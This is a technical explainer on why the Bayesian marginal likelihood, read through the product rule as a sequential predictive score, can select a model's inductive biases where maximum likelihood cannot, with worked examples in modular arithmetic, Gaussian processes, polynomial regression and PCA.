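# Why the marginal likelihood can choose a model's inductive biases

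## What are an inductive bias, a prior and a marginal likelihood?

The marginal likelihood, or Bayesian evidence, is the probability that a statistical model assigns to a dataset before being fitted to it. Statisticians use it to compare hypotheses. Machine learning researchers also use it to set quantities that ordinary training leaves fixed, such as how smooth a learned function should be. It is of interest because two models can fit the same training data equally well but make different predictions everywhere else, so choosing between them requires a criterion other than fit.

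*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example in arithmetic modulo 19, where only the remainder after division by 19 counts. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another. We observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function f(x) = x matches all three observations and predicts 0 at x = 0. The function f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also matches them, because the product is zero at each observed input, but it predicts 9 at x = 0. There are 19¹⁶ functions that match the observations, and equal numbers of them predict each of the nineteen possible values at 0. Most people would guess f(x) = x, but the three observations alone give no reason to prefer it.

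A preference for small classes of functions does not decide between the straight line and the cubic either. The line belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form a₁x + a₀, and the cubic belongs to a class of the same size, those of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Finding the second class contrived is itself a preference that people bring to the data.

Such a preference is an inductive bias, an assumption that a model uses to generalize from the observed data to new inputs. Smoothness and symmetry are common examples. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, distinguish a restriction bias, which excludes some functions, from a preference bias, which ranks functions without excluding them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for preference biases, reasoning that a modeller should not exclude any function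 that might describe the data.

### From a bias to a prior

Bayesian statistics represents an inductive bias as a probability distribution. Let y = (y₁, …, yₙ) be the observations at inputs x₁, …, xₙ. A model M has parameters w, and each setting of w fixes one function f from inputs to outputs. All probabilities below are conditional on the inputs, which the formulas omit.

The likelihood p(y | w, M) is the probability of the data under one particular setting of the parameters. In regression it usually expresses the assumption that each yᵢ equals f(xᵢ) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The prior p(w | M) is the distribution over parameters before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over parameters after the data:

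p(w | y, M) = p(y | w, M) p(w | M) / p(y | M)

To predict a new observation y′ at a new input, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all parameter settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

p(y′ | y, M) = ∫ p(y′ | w, M) p(w | y, M) dw

Conventional training keeps only one setting of w. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) treats that as a crude approximation to this integral, accurate only when the posterior has a sharp peak or the plausible settings all make similar predictions.

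The modulo-19 example shows what the prior contributes. Suppose the prior spreads its probability evenly over all 19¹⁹ functions. After three observations, the posterior is even over the 19¹⁶ functions that remain, and each possible value at x = 0 still has probability 1/19. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, a statistician who starts without an inductive bias learns nothing about unobserved inputs. If half of the prior probability instead goes to the 361 straight lines and half to the even spread over all functions, then after the same three observations, the only line that passes through all three points has a posterior probability of about 0.95.

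Predictions depend on the prior over functions, which follows from the prior over parameters and the form of the function. If f(x) = w₀ + w₁x and both weights have Gaussian priors, every function drawn from the prior is a straight line, and no amount of data can make the model predict a curve. A polynomial of high order allows curves, but its prior can still favour simple ones. Wilson's running example adds a penalty γʲwⱼ² on the coefficient of xʲ, with γ greater than 1. Up to a constant, that penalty is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior on wⱼ with variance 1/(2γʲ). With γ = 4, the prior standard deviation halves at each order, so the model uses high powers of x only where the data support them. A prior variance of exactly zero would turn this preference into a restriction by fixing the coefficient at zero.

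For this reason, MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), counts two models with the same parameters but different priors as different models. The Bayesian description shows where the assumptions in a prior are, as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes, but it does not justify them.

### The marginal likelihood

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the marginal likelihood:

p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | w, M) p(w | M) dw

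The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, describe it as the probability of generating the observed dataset from the model with parameters drawn at random from the prior. Someone who only wants the posterior for a single model can ignore it, because it does not depend on the parameters w, but it matters when there are several models to compare. If we took the maximum of the likelihood instead of the average, we would measure only how well the model can fit the data. By the product rule, the average equals the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each observation given the ones before it, so it measures how well the model predicts.

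The formula assigns a probability to every possible dataset, including the one observed. Wilson and Izmailov identify a model's inductive biases with this distribution, the relative probabilities that the model assigns to different datasets before any are observed. On that reading, comparing marginal likelihoods compares inductive biases directly, because each model's marginal likelihood is the probability that its distribution assigned to the observed data.

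Many models have hyperparameters θ, which set the prior or the model structure. In the linear regression example in the University of Edinburgh course notes *Bayesian model choice*, the hyperparameters are the prior standard deviation of the weights and the noise level. Each value of θ gives a different model with its own marginal likelihood p(y | θ), and a modeller can search for the value that makes it largest. This is called empirical Bayes or type-II maximum likelihood. It needs no held-out validation set and is less prone to overfitting than fitting the weights and hyperparameters together, though according to the notes, it can still overfit. A fully Bayesian treatment would also put a prior on θ and average over it, which is often hard to compute.

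The ratio of two marginal likelihoods, p(y | M₁) / p(y | M₂), is the Bayes factor. It measures how far the data should shift belief from one model towards the other, by a rule that Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, states as follows:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

In the modulo-19 example, a model with an even prior over the 361 straight lines gives the three observations a probability of 1/361, since exactly one line matches them. A model with an even prior over all functions gives them 1/19³, or 1/6859, so the Bayes factor is 19 in favour of the lines. But the contrived cubic class also contains exactly one function that matches, so its marginal likelihood is 1/361 too. The Bayes factor between the lines and the cubics is therefore 1, and only the prior odds or a fourth observation can separate them.

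MacKay discusses a more extreme case, the hypothesis that the data would be precisely the data that occurred. He calls it the "Sure Thing", a term from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. It has the highest possible marginal likelihood, but it must share its prior probability with an immense number of similar hypotheses, one for each possible dataset. Ranking models by marginal likelihood alone therefore assumes that the candidates have roughly equal prior odds and that nobody wrote one of them by copying from the data. The candidates have to come from somewhere other than Bayes' rule, which only compares the models it is given. Earlier experience can't be their ultimate source either. Ebtekar and colleagues use the same counting argument to show that learning a bias from past problems also requires a bias.

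In *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) recovered a calculation from a 1932 paper by the biologist. It shows how prior odds and marginal likelihoods combine. In the plant *Primula sinensis*, two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in eleven cases out of twelve, and their cross-over rate is then one half. In the remaining case they share a chromosome, and the rate may lie anywhere between zero and one half. Haldane imagined 400 seedlings with 160 cross-overs. If the genes lie on different chromosomes, the probability of that count is about 0.000013. If they share one, averaging the probability over the possible rates gives about 0.005. The Bayes factor is roughly 386 in favour of a shared chromosome. The prior odds were 11 to 1 against it, so the posterior odds are about 35 to 1 in favour, or a probability of 0.028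 that the chromosomes differ.

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, building on earlier work with Dorothy Wrinch, developed such comparisons into a general method in a 1935 paper and his 1939 book *Theory of Probability*. In 1992 MacKay applied the method, in a form due to Gull and Skilling, to interpolation and neural networks. *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood* (van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) then applied it to invariances. A function is invariant to a set of transformations if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation t in the set, meaning that transforming the input doesn't change the function's value.

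In practice, almost everyone works with the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, partly because the marginal likelihood itself can be too small for standard computer arithmetic to store. If a thousand observations contribute a factor of 0.1 each, their product is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, while its natural logarithm is about −2303. Logarithms also turn products into sums and ratios into differences, so a gap of 4.6 between two log marginal likelihoods corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 100. For discrete data, as MacKay notes, the negative logarithm to base 2 is the length in bits of the ideal shortest message that encodes the data using the model. For continuous data, the marginal likelihood is a density, which can exceed 1, so its logarithm can be positive. The logarithm's value then depends on the units of measurement, but the difference between two models' log marginal likelihoods does not.

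### Gaussian processes

For most models, the integral over w has no exact solution. Gaussian processes are an exception, at least when the noise is Gaussian, and many of the clearest demonstrations use them. A Gaussian process is a prior directly on functions. Rasmussen (2023), in *Gaussian Processes*, defines it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the random variables are the values f(x) at all possible inputs. A mean function, often zero, and a covariance function, or kernel, k(x, x′) specify the process completely.

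The kernel encodes the inductive bias. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²), where the hyperparameter ℓ is the lengthscale. With ℓ = 3, function values at inputs one unit apart have a correlation of 0.95, so functions drawn from the prior vary slowly. With ℓ = 0.3, the correlation is 0.004, so an observation at one input barely changes the prediction at the other.

Two facts about Gaussians supply the calculations. Suppose that a and b are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances A and C, and covariance B. Once b is known, a has mean (B/C)b and variance A − B²/C. This is how an observation at one input changes the prediction at another. The second fact concerns the data as a whole. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs and I the identity matrix. With a mean function of zero, the observations have a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero and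 covariance K + σ²I, so that

log p(y | M) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

where the vertical bars denote the determinant.

### A two-point example

The smallest useful example has two inputs, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1, with observations y₁ = 1.0 and y₂ = 0.9 and noise variance σ² = 0.1. It is a two-point version of a comparison that van der Wilk and colleagues made using a function of two coordinates whose value stays the same when the coordinates are swapped. We compare three Gaussian process models. Each gives both function values a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, but the models differ in how they relate f(−1) to f(+1).

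| Model | Assumption | Covariance of f(−1) and f(+1) | Covariance matrix of y₁ and y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | f(−x) = f(x) | 1 | [1.1, 1; 1, 1.1] |
| Unconstrained | independent values | 0 | [1.1, 0; 0, 1.1] |
| Antisymmetric | f(−x) = −f(x) | −1 | [1.1, −1; −1, 1.1] |

The noise is independent across observations, so it adds 0.1 to each variance and nothing to the covariances. The symmetric model is invariant under the reflection that sends x to −x. The antisymmetric model is equally restrictive, because in both models one function value determines the other, but in the antisymmetric model the two values have opposite signs. All three models give each observation, taken alone, the same distribution, with mean zero and variance 1.1. Any difference between their marginal likelihoods must therefore come from the joint distribution each model gives the two observations.

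## Why can maximum likelihood not choose between inductive biases?

Maximum likelihood fits a model M by finding the parameters w that maximise p(y | w, M). Ranking fitted models by the likelihood they reach does not work for choosing between inductive biases, because an assumption that narrows the set of available functions can never raise the maximum likelihood, even when the assumption is correct.

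### The nesting argument

Let F be the set of functions that a flexible model can represent, and let C be the subset that also satisfies some constraint, such as symmetry. Whichever function in C has the highest likelihood is also a member of F, so the best function in F does at least as well:

max p(y | f) over f in F ≥ max p(y | f) over f in C

The two sides are equal only if a best function in F satisfies the constraint. The proof holds whether or not the constraint is true, and for any amount of data. It relies on the fact that adding badly fitting functions to a set cannot lower the maximum. Adding them can lower an average, so the proof does not apply to the marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues make this point about constraints in general, and *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2022) makes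 it about invariances in neural networks.

In the two-point example (y₁ = 1.0, y₂ = 0.9, σ² = 0.1), the log likelihood of a function f is

log p(y | f) = −log(2π × 0.1) − [(1.0 − f(−1))² + (0.9 − f(+1))²] / 0.2

Each model does best by bringing its two function values as close to the observations as its constraint allows.

| Model | Best f(−1) and f(+1) | Sum of squared errors | Maximum log likelihood |
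|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.465 |
| Symmetric | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.440 |
| Antisymmetric | 0.05 and −0.05 | 1.805 | −8.560 |

These scores are strong evidence against antisymmetry. The best unconstrained function gives the data about 8,300 times the probability density that the best antisymmetric function does. But the symmetric model, whose assumption looks right, scores slightly lower than the model with no assumption.

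That small deficit is typical. The gap between the unconstrained and symmetric scores is (y₁ − y₂)² / 4σ². If the true function is symmetric, y₁ − y₂ is pure noise with variance 2σ², so the gap averages one half at any noise level. With m mirrored pairs of inputs and a free function value at each input, it averages m/2, so the unconstrained model's advantage grows with more data. If the noise variance is also estimated, the gap has no upper limit. The symmetric model's log likelihood peaks at 3.15, with a variance of 0.0025, but the unconstrained model fits the data exactly, so its likelihood grows without limit as the variance goes to zero.

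van der Wilk and colleagues saw the same ordering in the larger comparison behind this example. Their Gaussian process without the coordinate-swapping symmetry fitted the training data marginally better than the one with it. The symmetric process generalised much better, because observations on one side of the diagonal also informed its predictions on the other.

When the data contain no noise, models can tie exactly. In the modulo-19 example, the straight lines and the set of all functions each contain a function that gives the observations a probability of 1. If the truth is f(x) = x, the two models are still tied after eighteen observations, even though only one line remains and it predicts the nineteenth value correctly, while the larger set still contains nineteen functions, one for each possible value. The contrived cubics are ruled out at the fourth observation because none of them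 passes through all four points. In this example, maximum likelihood can therefore rule out a false constraint, but it never ranks a true constraint above the set of all functions for its correct predictions.

### Polynomial degree and subspace dimension

Polynomial models are nested, because a straight line is a cubic whose quadratic and cubic coefficients are zero. Suppose the true function is y = x and we observe 0.1, 0.9, 2.2 and 2.8 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, again with a noise variance of 0.1.

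| Degree | Maximum log likelihood | Prediction at x = 6 (truth: 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −21.571 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.519 | 5.73 |
| 2 | 0.569 | 4.78 |
| 3 | 0.929 | −11.6 |
| 4 or more | 0.929 | any value |

The score rises with the degree until the curve passes through every point, then stays level. The largest improvement, from degree 0 to degree 1, reflects real structure in the data, but the ranking gives no reason to stop there. From degree 4 upwards, the best fit is no longer unique, because we can add any multiple of x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) without changing the four fitted values. By choosing the multiple, we can give the prediction at x = 6 any value.

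The other standard case is principal component analysis, which summarises high-dimensional data by the few directions in which they vary most. In its probabilistic form, each p-dimensional observation is a linear function of k hidden Gaussian variables, plus noise of equal variance in every direction. The modeller has to choose k, the dimension of the subspace that holds the signal. Drton, McCormack and Windisch (2026), in *Asymptotics for Model Selection in Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis*, set out the nesting: each k gives a set of covariance matrices that strictly contains the set for k − 1, until k = p − 1 allows every covariance matrix. For data with mean zero, the maximum log likelihood is

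−(n/2) [log t₁ + … + log tₖ + (p − k) log t̄ₖ] + constant

where t₁ ≥ … ≥ tₚ are the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix, meaning the variances along its principal directions, and t̄ₖ is the average of the p − k smallest. Raising k by one takes an eigenvalue out of the average and gives it a term of its own. Because the logarithm is concave, this can only lower the bracket or leave it unchanged, so the likelihood never falls. It stays level only if all the remaining eigenvalues are exactly equal, and in a noisy sample they never are.

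Minka's *Automatic choice of dimensionality for PCA* simulates data with ten dimensions. Five carry signal, with variances of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five carry only noise, with variance 1. If the five smallest eigenvalues in a sample of 100 were 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, raising k, the number of dimensions the model treats as signal, from the correct 5 to the maximum of 9 would increase the log likelihood by 2.5, entirely by fitting noise. Minka instead chose k by an approximate marginal likelihood. This did about as well as cross-validation, which scores each candidate on held-out data, in this simulation and better in another with only ten observations.

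The approximation estimates the marginal likelihood from the height and curvature of a peak. Drton and colleagues later showed that the conditions for this fail exactly when the true covariance also belongs to a smaller model, which is when the choice of k matters most. They derived a corrected criterion that selects the smallest true model with probability approaching one as the amount of data grows.

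### Why a penalty does not solve the problem

Practitioners usually add a penalty to the training loss rather than maximise the likelihood alone. A common penalty is ½α‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Like Wilson's penalty on polynomial coefficients, it equals the negative log density of a Gaussian prior up to a constant, here with variance v = 1/α. A well-chosen α can greatly improve predictions, but α is itself an inductive bias that has to be chosen.

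Minimising the penalised loss cannot select a useful penalty strength α. For any weights, the penalty only adds to the loss, so the loss is smallest at α = 0. TU Delft's *Learning and Model Selection* shows that minimising over the penalty strength therefore always returns the most flexible model. The usual remedy is to pick α on a validation set, using data that the training objective did not use.

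We could instead restore the prior's normalising constant, which the penalty leaves out, and maximise the joint density p(y | w) p(w | v) over both the weights and the prior variance. This fails in the opposite direction. If all k weights are zero, the prior density is (2πv)^(−k/2), which grows without limit as v shrinks towards zero, while the likelihood stays fixed. The joint density therefore has no maximum, and trying to maximise it leads towards a model that ignores the data.

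We can watch this happen in the two-point example by treating the unconstrained model's two function values as weights with a common prior variance v. For a given v, the best joint log density is

0.465 − log(2πv) − 1.81 / (2v + 0.2)

The objective has a sensible local maximum of −2.15 at v = 0.69, but it is higher when v is close to zero. It is −1.20 at v = 10⁻⁴ and 3.39 at v = 10⁻⁶, where the fitted values are about 0.00001 and the observations are 1.0 and 0.9. Every further hundredfold cut in v adds another 4.6. *On Bayesian Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes the same shape in a curve-fitting problem, with a reasonable optimum near a variance of 1 and a "pathological maximum" near zero. It suggests limiting the variance or supplying other prior information about it, but the modeller has to choose those limits or that information.

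Whether joint maximisation sends v to zero or to infinity depends on how the model is parameterised. If we write each function value as √v × u, where u has a standard Gaussian prior, the prior over functions stays the same, but the density of u no longer involves v. Joint maximisation then sends v to infinity, because u can shrink as v grows, which keeps the exact fit to the data while the penalty from u's prior almost vanishes. *Hyperparameter Estimation in Bayesian MAP Estimation* (2019) traces the difference to a log-determinant term that appears in only one form of the objective. The marginal likelihood is the same in both forms because it integrates over the function values, or equivalently over u.

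In *Hyperparameters*, MacKay examined a third option, averaging over the prior variance first and then maximising over the weights. With a flat prior on log α, the averaged prior density is proportional to 1 / ‖w‖ᵏ, which is still infinite at zero. In his example, four objects have measured values of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, the noise standard deviation is 1, and the unknown prior standard deviation is between 0.1 and 10. The method gives reasonable estimates of 2.8, −2.8, 2.4 and −2.4. MacKay then adds four unmeasured objects. They carry no information, yet the estimates for the first four shrink to 0.040, −0.040, 0.035 and −0.035. If we instead choose the variance by maximising the marginal likelihood, the unmeasured objects do not affect the estimates, though this procedure can still overfit.

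Another option is to reward the constraint directly. In *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020) average a network's outputs over random rotations of the input and learn the range of angles from the training data. In one of their tasks, the loss was flat while the range stayed within the data's true invariance, and rose sharply beyond it. They therefore add a term, weighted by λ, that favours wider ranges. They report that performance barely changes for λ between 0.01 and 0.1, since even a small reward is enough to widen the range where the loss is flat.

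This is a good practical answer to a tie, but the preference for wide ranges comes from the designers. Noise can also turn the tie into a small deficit for the constrained model. In the two-point example, the symmetric model beats the unconstrained one only if the bonus for constraints exceeds 0.025, and with a bonus above 9.025 the antisymmetric model beats the unconstrained one too. Likelihood gives no way to choose a bonus between those values. Immer and colleagues add that the method depends on how one parameterises the invariance and may need a validation set to tune λ.

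van der Ouderaa, Immer and van der Wilk (2023), in *Learning Layer-wise Equivariances Automatically using Gradients*, give an idea of what the missing incentive can cost. A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer that reuses the same weights at every image position, so convolutional layers form a subspace of fully connected ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network trained with a regularised likelihood reached 82.8% test accuracy. A network that added a fully connected path to each convolutional one, and so could represent everything the first network could, reached 76.9%. In three other versions of the comparison the extra freedom cost between 1.2 and 23.7 percentage points, so the damage depends heavily on how the designers parameterise the layers.

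### Networks that generalise anyway

One objection is that engineers train neural networks by maximising likelihood, often until they fit the training data perfectly, and many of these networks generalise well. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this benign interpolation. They also review evidence that test error may fall again as a network grows past the size at which it can fit all the training data. In such cases, choosing the largest model is not a mistake.

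The objection shows that a good bias is present, but not that the likelihood selected it. In an experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, Zhang and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones. The same kinds of network fitted both the real and the random labels almost perfectly, although the random labels left nothing to learn. Only test error, not training error, distinguished the two cases. Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common regularisers, and accuracy on real labels fell only slightly. Most of the useful bias must therefore come from the architecture and the training procedure.

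Linear regression shows how a training procedure can supply an inductive bias. If we fit f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to a single noiseless observation, y = 2 at x = (1, 1), every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits perfectly. Gradient descent from zero ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest norm, and predicts 1 at the new input (1, 0). If it starts from (2, 0), it stays there and predicts 2. If we record x₂ in units a tenth the size, so that its value is 10, gradient descent from zero predicts about 0.02. The predictions differ because of the starting point and the units, but all three runs end with a training loss of zero, so the loss gives no grounds for preferring any of them.

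Researchers still disagree about what makes the bias of real networks a good one. Several, including Wilson, hold that networks favour simple functions among those that fit perfectly, and that this is why they generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training breaks ties but find a gap in the explanation, because they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single function to generalisation. Classical learning theory has comparable theorems for the simplicity of a whole class of functions. The simplicity of a single function depends on the language or parameterisation used to describe it, much as the smallest-norm solution above depended on the units. The bounds that do apply to individual trained networks rely on a prior, and are tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under that prior.

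One way to close the gap is to argue for a particular bias in a particular domain. Batterman and Woodward (2025), cited by Sterkenburg and colleagues, attribute the success of deep networks on photographs to statistical regularities that real images share. Teney and colleagues (2025) find that the same bias has limits, because networks with the standard activation function are close to optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to tabular data.

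## What does the product rule show the marginal likelihood to measure?

The marginal likelihood measures how well a model predicts data it has not yet learned from, whereas maximum likelihood scores a model on the same data used to set its parameters. The product rule of probability, p(a, b) = p(a) p(b | a), shows why. The probability of a and b together is the probability of a multiplied by the probability of b given a. If a and b are parts of a dataset, p(b | a) is the probability the model assigns to b after learning from a.

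### The derivation

For two observations, the product rule gives

p(y₁, y₂ | M) = p(y₁ | M) p(y₂ | y₁, M)

A third observation adds the factor p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, M), and so on up to yₙ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(y₁, …, yₙ | M) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, M)

This is exact, and it does not require the model to be true.

To see what a single factor is, we bring back the parameters w. Let D stand for the observations before yᵢ. Then

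p(yᵢ | D, M) = ∫ p(yᵢ, w | D, M) dw

= ∫ p(yᵢ | w, D, M) p(w | D, M) dw

= ∫ p(yᵢ | w, M) p(w | D, M) dw

The first line sums over all the parameter settings that could have produced yᵢ, and the second applies the product rule again. The third line assumes that once we know w, the earlier observations give no further information about yᵢ. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) states this assumption in its version of the derivation. The assumption holds when the noise is independent. In a time series with correlated noise, we can't drop D from p(yᵢ | w, D, M), but the sum over observations still holds.

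The last line is the posterior predictive, with D as the training data. So each factor is the probability that the model gives to yᵢ after learning from only the observations before it. For the first observation, D is empty, so the model predicts y₁ from its prior alone.

The likelihood of a fitted model also splits into one factor per observation, p(yᵢ | ŵ, M), but the fitted parameters ŵ depend on all n observations, including yᵢ itself. In the two-point example, the best unconstrained function passes exactly through y₂ = 0.9, which gives that observation a log density of 0.232. When the same model predicts y₂ from y₁, the log density is −1.335. *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of a tutorial at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, calls the optimism that results when an observation contributes to its own forecast "substitution bias". None of the factors in the marginal likelihood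 has this bias.

In forecasting, the log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, interpret the log Bayes factor between two models as the difference between the models' log scores. The log score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe, rather than a more confident or more cautious one.

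The pieces of the dataset can be larger than one observation. If we split y into chunks Y₁, …, Y_C, the same argument gives

log p(y | M) = log p(Y₁ | M) + log p(Y₂ | Y₁, M) + … + log p(Y_C | Y₁, …, Y_C₋₁, M)

Each term here is the joint probability of a chunk, which is generally not the product of the separate probabilities of its members. In the modulo-19 example, 19 straight lines remain after the observation f(4) = 4, so f(8) = 8 has probability 1/19, and so does f(11) = 11. But the same line passes through both points, so the pair has probability 1/19, not 1/361. A joint prediction includes what the model would learn from one member of the chunk about the others, so the total does not depend on the size of the chunks.

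### The two-point example, one observation at a time

Suppose the observation y₁ = 1.0 at x = −1 arrives first. All three models give it the same distribution, so they all receive the same score:

−½ log(2π × 1.1) − 1.0² / (2 × 1.1) = −1.421

The units are nats, the units of natural logarithms.

The models differ in their predictions of y₂ given y₁. In the symmetric model, y₁ and y₂ have covariance 1, so the rule for jointly Gaussian variables gives y₂ a mean of (1/1.1) × 1.0 = 0.909 and a variance of 1.1 − 1²/1.1 = 0.191. In the antisymmetric model, the covariance is −1, which reverses the sign of the mean and leaves the variance the same. In the unconstrained model, the covariance is zero, so y₁ has no effect on the prediction.

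| Model | Prediction for y₂ (mean ± standard deviation) | Score for y₁ = 1.0 | Score for y₂ = 0.9 | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.909 ± 0.437 | −1.421 | −0.091 | −1.512 |
| Unconstrained | 0 ± 1.049 | −1.421 | −1.335 | −2.756 |
| Antisymmetric | −0.909 ± 0.437 | −1.421 | −8.663 | −10.084 |

The whole difference between the models comes from y₂. The symmetric model makes a narrow prediction close to the observed value. The unconstrained model's prediction is so wide that its score could not have exceeded −0.967 for any value of y₂. The antisymmetric model's prediction is exactly as narrow as the symmetric model's, but it is centered more than four standard deviations from the observation.

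The unconstrained model's maximum log likelihood was 0.025 nats higher than the symmetric model's, but its log marginal likelihood is 1.244 nats lower, a Bayes factor of about 3.5 in favor of the symmetric model. This is modest evidence, as one would expect from two observations, but it accumulates. Suppose there are m mirrored pairs of inputs, the function values are independent from pair to pair, and the symmetric model's assumptions are correct. The symmetric model's log marginal likelihood is then higher by about 0.88m nats on average, whereas its maximum log likelihood is lower by an average of m/2.

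### Why the order drops out

The data in this example have no natural order, so we could equally have started with y₂. For the symmetric model, y₂ = 0.9 then scores −1.335, which is better than the −1.421 that y₁ scored when it came first, because 0.9 is closer to the prior mean of zero. But the second prediction is now slightly worse. After seeing y₂, the model predicts 0.818 for y₁, misses by 0.182 and scores −0.178, compared with −0.091 for the second point in the original order. The total is still −1.512, apart from rounding in the last digit.

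The total stays the same because both calculations factorise the same joint probability:

p(y₁ | M) p(y₂ | y₁, M) = p(y₁, y₂ | M) = p(y₂ | M) p(y₁ | y₂, M)

If a change of order raises one term, the others together must fall by the same amount. With independent noise, we can also see that order doesn't matter from the original integral, which averages the product of the separate likelihoods p(yᵢ | w, M) over the prior. Multiplying them in a different order gives the same product. In regression, each observation must keep its own input when the order changes.

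Other ways of scoring forecasts lack this property. If we add up the squared errors of the symmetric model's mean predictions, we get 1.000 when y₁ comes first and 0.843 when y₂ does. In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, Fong and Holmes (2019) consider sequential scores built from a continuous function that decreases as the loss grows. They prove that only the log posterior predictive gives a total that never depends on how we order or partition the observations.

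The score does not depend on the order in which the data are predicted. *Efficient Approximations for the Marginal Likelihood of Incomplete Data* (2013), which compares networks of dependence between variables, concludes that the network with the highest marginal likelihood is the best sequential predictor of the data under the log score, whatever the order. The marginal likelihood is therefore also an average over all orders, which Fong and Holmes use to connect it to cross-validation. Computing the total does not require retraining a model n times. For a Gaussian process with Gaussian noise, for example, the formula for the joint density gives it in one calculation.

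### The area under a learning curve

The negative of each log score is a loss, which is large when the model gave the outcome a low probability. Plotting the loss on each observation against the number of observations already learned from gives a learning curve. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* that the negative log marginal likelihood is the area under this curve. A model whose predictions become accurate after a few observations has a small area under its curve, and therefore a high marginal likelihood.

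The modulo-19 example gives simple curves. Suppose the true function is f(x) = x and we observe it at x = 4, 8 and 11, then at fifteen of the remaining inputs. Guessing uniformly among the nineteen values gives a loss of log 19 ≈ 2.944.

| Observations already learned from | Straight lines | All functions | Contrived cubics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.944 | 2.944 | 2.944 |
| 1 | 2.944 | 2.944 | 2.944 |
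| 2 | 0 | 2.944 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.944 | infinite |
| 4 to 17 (each) | 0 | 2.944 | – |
| Area after 18 observations | 5.89 | 53.0 | infinite |

Two points determine a line, so the lines' loss falls to zero at the third observation and stays there. The loss for the model with an even prior over all functions stays constant. After eighteen observations, these two models still have the same maximum likelihood, but the log marginal likelihood of the lines is 47 nats higher. The cubics do about as well as the lines for three observations, but they assign probability zero to the fourth, so their marginal likelihood is zero from then on.

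The horizontal axis of this curve counts observations, not optimiser steps. Lyle and colleagues likewise define training speed as the number of data points a model needs before its posterior is accurate. The usual loss curve for a neural network is different, because the network may train on the same data many times.

### A symmetric function of two coordinates

van der Wilk and colleagues use chunks to explain why the marginal likelihood prefers the symmetric process in their coordinate-swapping example. The diagonal divides the square of inputs into mirror-image halves. We can take the observations in the top-left half as the first chunk and those in the bottom-right half as the second.

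A Gaussian process without the symmetry generalises only locally. Its kernel lets an observation influence predictions at nearby inputs, so after training on the top-left half, its predictions for most of the other half stay close to the prior and are very uncertain. The invariant process has to predict the same value at (b, a) as at (a, b). What it learns on one side of the diagonal therefore also applies on the other, and its predictions for the other half are confident and correct. This gives it a much higher marginal likelihood, despite its slightly worse fit to the training data. If the process had been antisymmetric instead, its predictions would have been confident and wrong, and its marginal likelihood would have been poor.

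The pattern is the same as in the two-point example, but with many observations instead of one. The division into halves makes the comparison easy to follow but does not affect the result. If the observations arrived in random order, the invariant process would have the same total advantage, spread over many smaller terms. Van der Wilk and colleagues then apply the criterion to transformations of handwritten digits.

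### The prequential principle

Well before this work, Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) proposed judging models by their record of forecasts. The approach is called "prequential", a contraction of "predictive sequential". Dawid and Vovk's *Prequential probability* describes turning a method of inference into a forecasting system and measuring how well its one-step-ahead forecasts do. The data may come in time order, or the statistician may arrange them in a sequence. Dawid's lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, add the rule "No peeping", which requires the forecaster to commit to a forecast before learning the outcome.

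Dawid and Vovk also formulate the weak prequential principle, under which any assessment of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed, not on what the forecaster would have said had events gone differently. A significance level usually violates the principle, because it depends on the probability of results that did not occur. The marginal likelihood satisfies it. The lines and the cubics therefore tied after three observations, because their forecasts had been identical up to that point.

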